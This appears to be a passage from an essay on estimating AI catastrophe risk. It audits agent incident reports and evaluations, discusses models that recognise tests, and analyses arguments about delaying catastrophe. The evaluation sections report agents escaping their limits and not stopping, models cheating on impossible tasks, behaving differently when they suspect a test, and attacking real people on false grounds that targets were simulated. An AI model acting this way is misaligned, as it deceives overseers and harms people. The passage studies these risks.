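To check whether such data exist, Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the agent's surroundings allowed an effect outside its limits. In 13, the agent carried on when it should have stopped or asked for help, and five reports contain no information about stopping. Reports written after an escape describe the successful attempt but omit how many others the agent made and how many its surroundings blocked.

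One agent, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did try to stop. It entered a command to abandon its task, but a setup error made the command fail, and the agent tried seven more times to give up. Counting only outcomes would group it with the agents that never tried to stop.

The 102 evaluations are no more complete, and none recorded everything needed to estimate the model's probabilities. Of these, 87 recorded actions outside the agent's limits or violations of the task's rules, 26 treated stopping safely as a full, separate outcome, and only 20 did both. The results of 79 don't distinguish agents that failed from agents that ran out of attempts.

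The audit's questions came from Bouke's model, so they favor what that model requires, and a second reader often disagreed about details. Still, no evaluation would qualify even if every unclear answer were counted in its favor. The missing data matter because small changes in the setup can have large effects. In ImpossibleBench, a test built from tasks that can't be done honestly, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on 9% when it could ask a person for help instead. Bouke points out that this option may have made GPT-5 stop more often, cheat less readily, or both, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

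Even complete records would cover only the attempts in the test. An agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently as they run out, and e/h is the long-run chance of escape only if the probabilities never change.

### Tests that a model recognizes

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it will in real use. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, found reason to doubt this. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are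 weakening, some faster than expected.

A cautious engineer might count only the tests in which the model showed no such suspicion. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of 1,000 tests without a failure, about 40 would count, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. That limit may be too high, because a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior, or too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

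The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating. The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in its instructions identified the task as part of a test of its behavior. The older model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The author calls the results very tentative.

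OpenAI found the opposite with six of its own models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real programming work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose respected the warnings in 61% of runs, compared with 23% for models that thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions. The second group may have taken the warnings for a trick. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

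To correct for test awareness, evaluators would need to know how much it changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's investigators linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of their audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model. But the company published little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse.

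Bad behavior in a test still counts against a model that thought the situation was unreal. In a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would have a perfect record until people relied on it, and the tests would merely have postponed the failure.

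### When the safety argument is wrong

Since a clean record can't establish zero risk, the case for it has to rest on an argument, such as a proof that a checker has no faults. But arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how this limits the risk estimates that anyone can credibly give. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

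P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Even if that is zero, the total risk still includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the risk is one in a million.

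The problem is worse for claims of permanent safety, because the chance of catastrophe given a flaw grows with time. Suppose the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a constant hazard of 0.001% a year. Over a century, this gives the one-in-a-million risk above. Over unlimited time, a flaw would make catastrophe certain, so the total risk equals the chance of a flaw, one in a thousand. A credible claim of lower total risk needs either a better argument or a reason to think the danger would fade even if the argument were flawed.

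Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the argument still has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. That may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if they received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. A standard Java search program had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists. Proofs of AI safety can contain similar errors. In one case, a wrongly estimated constant let unsafe changes past a supposedly sound gate.

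*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40). Suppose his reasoning had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and an error would leave a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The risk would then be 10^(−18), at least 10^22 times his figure.

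Allowing for possible error nearly always raises a risk estimate that is near zero, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. A moderate estimate could just as well fall as rise.

Ord and colleagues don't think this makes the search for safety hopeless, because a second argument may be sound even if the first is flawed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The flaws are independent only if the arguments don't share a premise.

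In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. For about 25 years, researchers had relied on this premise in a great many results showing that other problems are hard. A computer could check the model's proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

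It is still true that those other problems would be hard if the hypothesis held, but this no longer gives a reason to think that they are. Some may be hard anyway. Having many results didn't make the conclusion safer, because they all depended on the same hypothesis. And much of the evidence for that hypothesis had been a clean record, decades in which people looked for a much faster method and didn't find one.

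## Is it worth delaying a catastrophe that cannot be avoided?

Delaying an unavoidable catastrophe is worthwhile if the time gained outweighs any extra harm the delay causes. Often the delay causes no extra harm, which is why doctors treat patients they can't cure. But three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may be an exception, because they let AI grow more powerful before it fails.

### The doomed climber

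Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she falls now, but she may die if she falls from higher up, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

They think AI may be in the same position, and set out the argument in four premises:

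1. A failure is certain. Sooner or later, AI will cause a disaster, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

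If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

The second premise is only about averages. There may be spikes or pillows under the climber, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous later.

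*AI Survival Stories* (2025), a later paper by two of the same philosophers and Simon Goldstein, supports the third premise. Many existing AI systems have almost no chance of causing serious harm, yet developers go on to build more powerful ones as long as their current systems seem safe.

### Why fewer failures are not enough

Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that safety measures make failures rarer. They argue that if failures are rarer, the first one comes later, and AI keeps growing more powerful in the meantime.

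Suppose that a failure today would do an amount of harm D, and that this amount grows by 5% a year. (All growth and decline here is continuous.) If the hazard rate is a constant h and harm grows at a rate g, the expected harm of the first failure is

D × h/(h − g)

With a hazard rate of 10% a year, that is (0.10/0.05)D, or 2D. A safety measure that cuts the hazard rate to 7.5% raises this value to (0.075/0.025)D, or 3D. The expected wait also rises, from 10 years to 13.3.

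Most of the extra harm comes from rare, very late failures, and the median harm rises only from 1.4D to 1.6D. If the hazard rate fell to 5% or less, the expected harm would be infinite, although at 5% half of all first failures would still cause less than 2D of harm.

Cappelen and colleagues say that only "Optimistic Optimism", the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows, would answer the argument. In the example, the hazard rate would have to fall by more than 5% a year. If it started at 7.5% and fell by 10% a year, the expected harm would be 0.93D, and AI would have a 47% chance of never failing.

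This condition is stricter than the one for long-run survival. If the hazard rate fell by only 4% a year, the cumulative hazard would still be finite, and AI would have a 15% chance of never failing. But the expected harm would be infinite, because harm would grow faster than the hazard fell.

### Three obstacles to near-perfect safety

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve this quickly. Only the first comes close to implying a hazard floor.

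Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the monitoring software or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be. If that limit is fixed and people keep running AI that could cause a disaster, the risk cannot fall below a certain level, called the hazard floor.

However, even if each safeguard can lower the hazard only so far, adding more safeguards can keep lowering it, just as extra backup copies make losing a file less likely. The exception is when all the safeguards share a weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared.

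The second obstacle is that each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.

This doesn't imply a hazard floor. Suppose that every tenfold cut in the hazard rate takes twelve times as much effort. If effort grows by 5% a year, the hazard rate falls by about 4.6% a year, which is fast enough to give AI some chance of never failing. But if harm also grows by 5% a year, it grows slightly faster than the hazard rate falls.

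The third obstacle applies to the hope that more powerful AI will help make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate. They compare the two to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor, both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, disaster follows the first time he falls behind. *AI Survival Stories* adds that new capabilities may appear before anyone knows how to control them.

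Such periods make failure certain only if they keep returning and their risks don't shrink fast enough. If safety's lead tends to grow, AI may never fail, just as a gambler with favorable odds may never be ruined.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc makes a related criticism of *AI Survival Stories*. He argues that *AI Survival Stories* doesn't show that extremely powerful AI will enter into destructive conflict with people. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their arguments make attempts to align AI with human goals less likely to succeed, but don't prove that those attempts will fail.

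The argument against safety measures is much weaker when failure is not certain. If the measure in the example has more than a one-in-three chance of making AI permanently safe, and otherwise cuts the hazard rate from 10% to 7.5%, it lowers the expected harm even without counting the extra years.

### Limiting the damage

Another reply is that even if failure is certain, we can make it less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they think the same three obstacles apply to larger disasters, and that undoing damage may be even harder than preventing it. It is easy to throw a stone into a pond, but canceling the ripples would take extremely precise movements.

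That shows only that limiting damage is difficult. They argue that it could also backfire by changing when failures happen. If failures come later, AI will be more powerful when it fails. Even if the average date stays the same, the possible dates may be more spread out, which raises the expected harm when harm grows at an increasing pace. In the example, a failure that is certain to come in year 20 does 2.7D of harm, while one that is equally likely to come in year 10 or year 30 does 3.1D on average.

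A measure that delays a catastrophe can offset the added harm from the delay if it also reduces the damage enough. If it cuts the hazard rate from 10% to 7.5% and reduces the harm of any failure by a third, the expected harm stays at 2D. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures may work this way. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so she might be better off with them.

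### What happens after the first failure

The remaining replies concern more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate one of them with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Suppose only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack worse, because that attack is now on the town, but saving the village is obviously right.

They answer that the future of AI is less certain. A small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and so bring the final catastrophe closer. Both are possible, but neither follows from the four premises.

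The argument depends heavily on whether AI keeps growing after a failure. Suppose it does, and failures continue at the same rate. Cutting the hazard rate from 10% to 7.5% then lowers the expected total harm over 30 years from 7.0D to 5.2D. In that case the second premise is false, because the safety measure makes the first failure worse on average but reduces total harm by preventing a quarter of all failures.

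This makes the definition of failure important. It is much easier to be certain that AI will someday kill 10,000 people than that it will kill everyone. But a disaster that kills 10,000 people may not stop AI development, in which case later disasters count too.

Some people may hope that a more serious first failure would teach researchers more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This reply is convincing only if each failure returns AI to a low level of power, as a fall returns the climber to the ground.

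*AI Survival Stories* describes a case in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a later system destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research that led to the later one.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this argument appealing but doubt that anyone should act on it, because it is ethically questionable to let people die for a ban that may never come or may not be needed. Companies might also dismiss an accident as a fault they can fix. And a dangerous AI system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no useful warning.

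Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, but want people to be ready to push for a ban if one happens. But even a successful ban might only delay the catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* points out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but that no such reaction has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

### What the extra years are worth

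The comparison between 2D and 3D leaves out the benefit of the delay. The safety measure adds 3.3 expected years before the failure, but it also increases the expected harm by D, the harm a failure would do today. It is therefore worthwhile if a good year is worth more than 0.3D.

If AI's benefits also grow by 5% a year, the measure is easier to justify. The expected total benefit before the failure rises from 20 to 40 times the first year's benefit, so the measure is worthwhile if the first year's benefit is more than 0.05D.

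The answer also depends on whether the harm has a maximum. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that the harm from AI has a similar limit, since AI might enslave or torture people instead of killing them.

| Maximum harm | Expected harm, 10% hazard | Expected harm, 7.5% hazard | The delay is worthwhile if a good year is worth more than |
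|---|---|---|---|
| D (already reached) | D | D | 0 |
| 2D | 1.5D | 1.59D | 0.03D |
| 10D | 1.9D | 2.37D | 0.14D |
| 100D | 1.99D | 2.8D | 0.24D |
| No maximum | 2D | 3D | 0.30D |

(Harm grows by 5% a year until it reaches the maximum. Each good year has the same value.)

If a failure today would already kill everyone, delaying the catastrophe adds good years and makes it no worse. *AI Survival Stories* similarly recommends in a footnote trying to delay the arrival of powerful AI if every path to survival fails.

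### Stopping the climb

Unlike chalk, a pause in AI development stops the climb. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the climber example fits proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which call for a halt, very poorly.

In the growing-harm example, suppose a five-year pause stops both failures and the growth of AI, after which everything continues as before. The expected harm remains 2D, while the expected number of good years rises from 10 to 15. If the pause stopped failures but AI kept growing, the expected harm would rise to about 2.6D. If the pause stopped AI from growing but existing systems kept their 10% hazard rate, the expected number of good years would stay at 10 and the expected harm would fall to 1.6D.

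A pause is worth more if people use it to lower the later hazard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a race between the level of AI a developer can handle safely and the level its AI has reached. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next replaces it.

### The value of one safer century

In the climber argument, the delayed catastrophe is worse. Thorstad asks how much a delay is worth when the catastrophe stays the same. *High risk, low reward* uses a Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, where each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century has the same risk of extinction, r. Extinction is therefore certain eventually.

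Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives the century, gains v and then faces the same prospects again. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The reduction is therefore worth fr × v/r, or

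fv

Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century. It guarantees that humanity survives this century, but the risk in each later century stays the same. If that risk is 20% per century, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v.

This result does not depend on the current level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it saves more people now, but they have less of a future to look forward to. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if it starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20%.

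Thorstad tests whether other assumptions would make reducing the risk much more valuable. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk this century is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If the tenth is worth a hundred times as much, the cut is worth 4.5v. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth about 0.56v. Even a 90% cut in every century is worth only 45v, because a risk of 2% a century would remain.

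### If later centuries are safer

The value of a safer century can be far higher if the risk later falls, because surviving this century may then give humanity a very long future. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk stays at 20% for a number of dangerous centuries and then drops to a lower level for good:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
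|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so the later safety adds almost nothing.

The risk doesn't have to drop suddenly. Suppose it is 20% this century and each later century's risk is 90% of the previous century's. A civilization that survives this century then has about a 15% chance of lasting forever. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of permanent survival. If the future could last a billion years, or ten million centuries, that would be worth about 30,000v.

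People dispute whether the risk will fall like this, but even a small chance that it will can account for most of the cut's expected value. A 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries adds 1.6v, which is 16 times the whole value of the cut in the Simple Model. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's position therefore requires near certainty that humanity won't bring the risk down to almost nothing. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, similarly complains that academic critics think too little about which model of the risk is right.

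This is a good objection to treating the Simple Model as the whole answer. But the result then depends on how likely people think the safer future is, and they have little evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.001%. *High risk, low reward* also warns about letting tiny chances of enormous gains decide what people should do. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) concludes that correcting common errors in such calculations brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

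Delaying a catastrophe can be well worth it even if none of the hopes for later come true. If about eight billion people are alive at any time, a century of human existence adds up to 800 billion years of life. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 80 billion of those years. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth about ten months of one person's life, so Thorstad is right that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

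A more realistic case is Shulman and Thornley's estimate that spending $400 billion could lower a decade's risk from 1.85% to 1.75%. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and every later decade carries a risk of 1.85%, so extinction is certain eventually. By the same formula, the spending would give humanity about half a year more, or 4.3 billion years of life in total, at roughly $90 per year of life.
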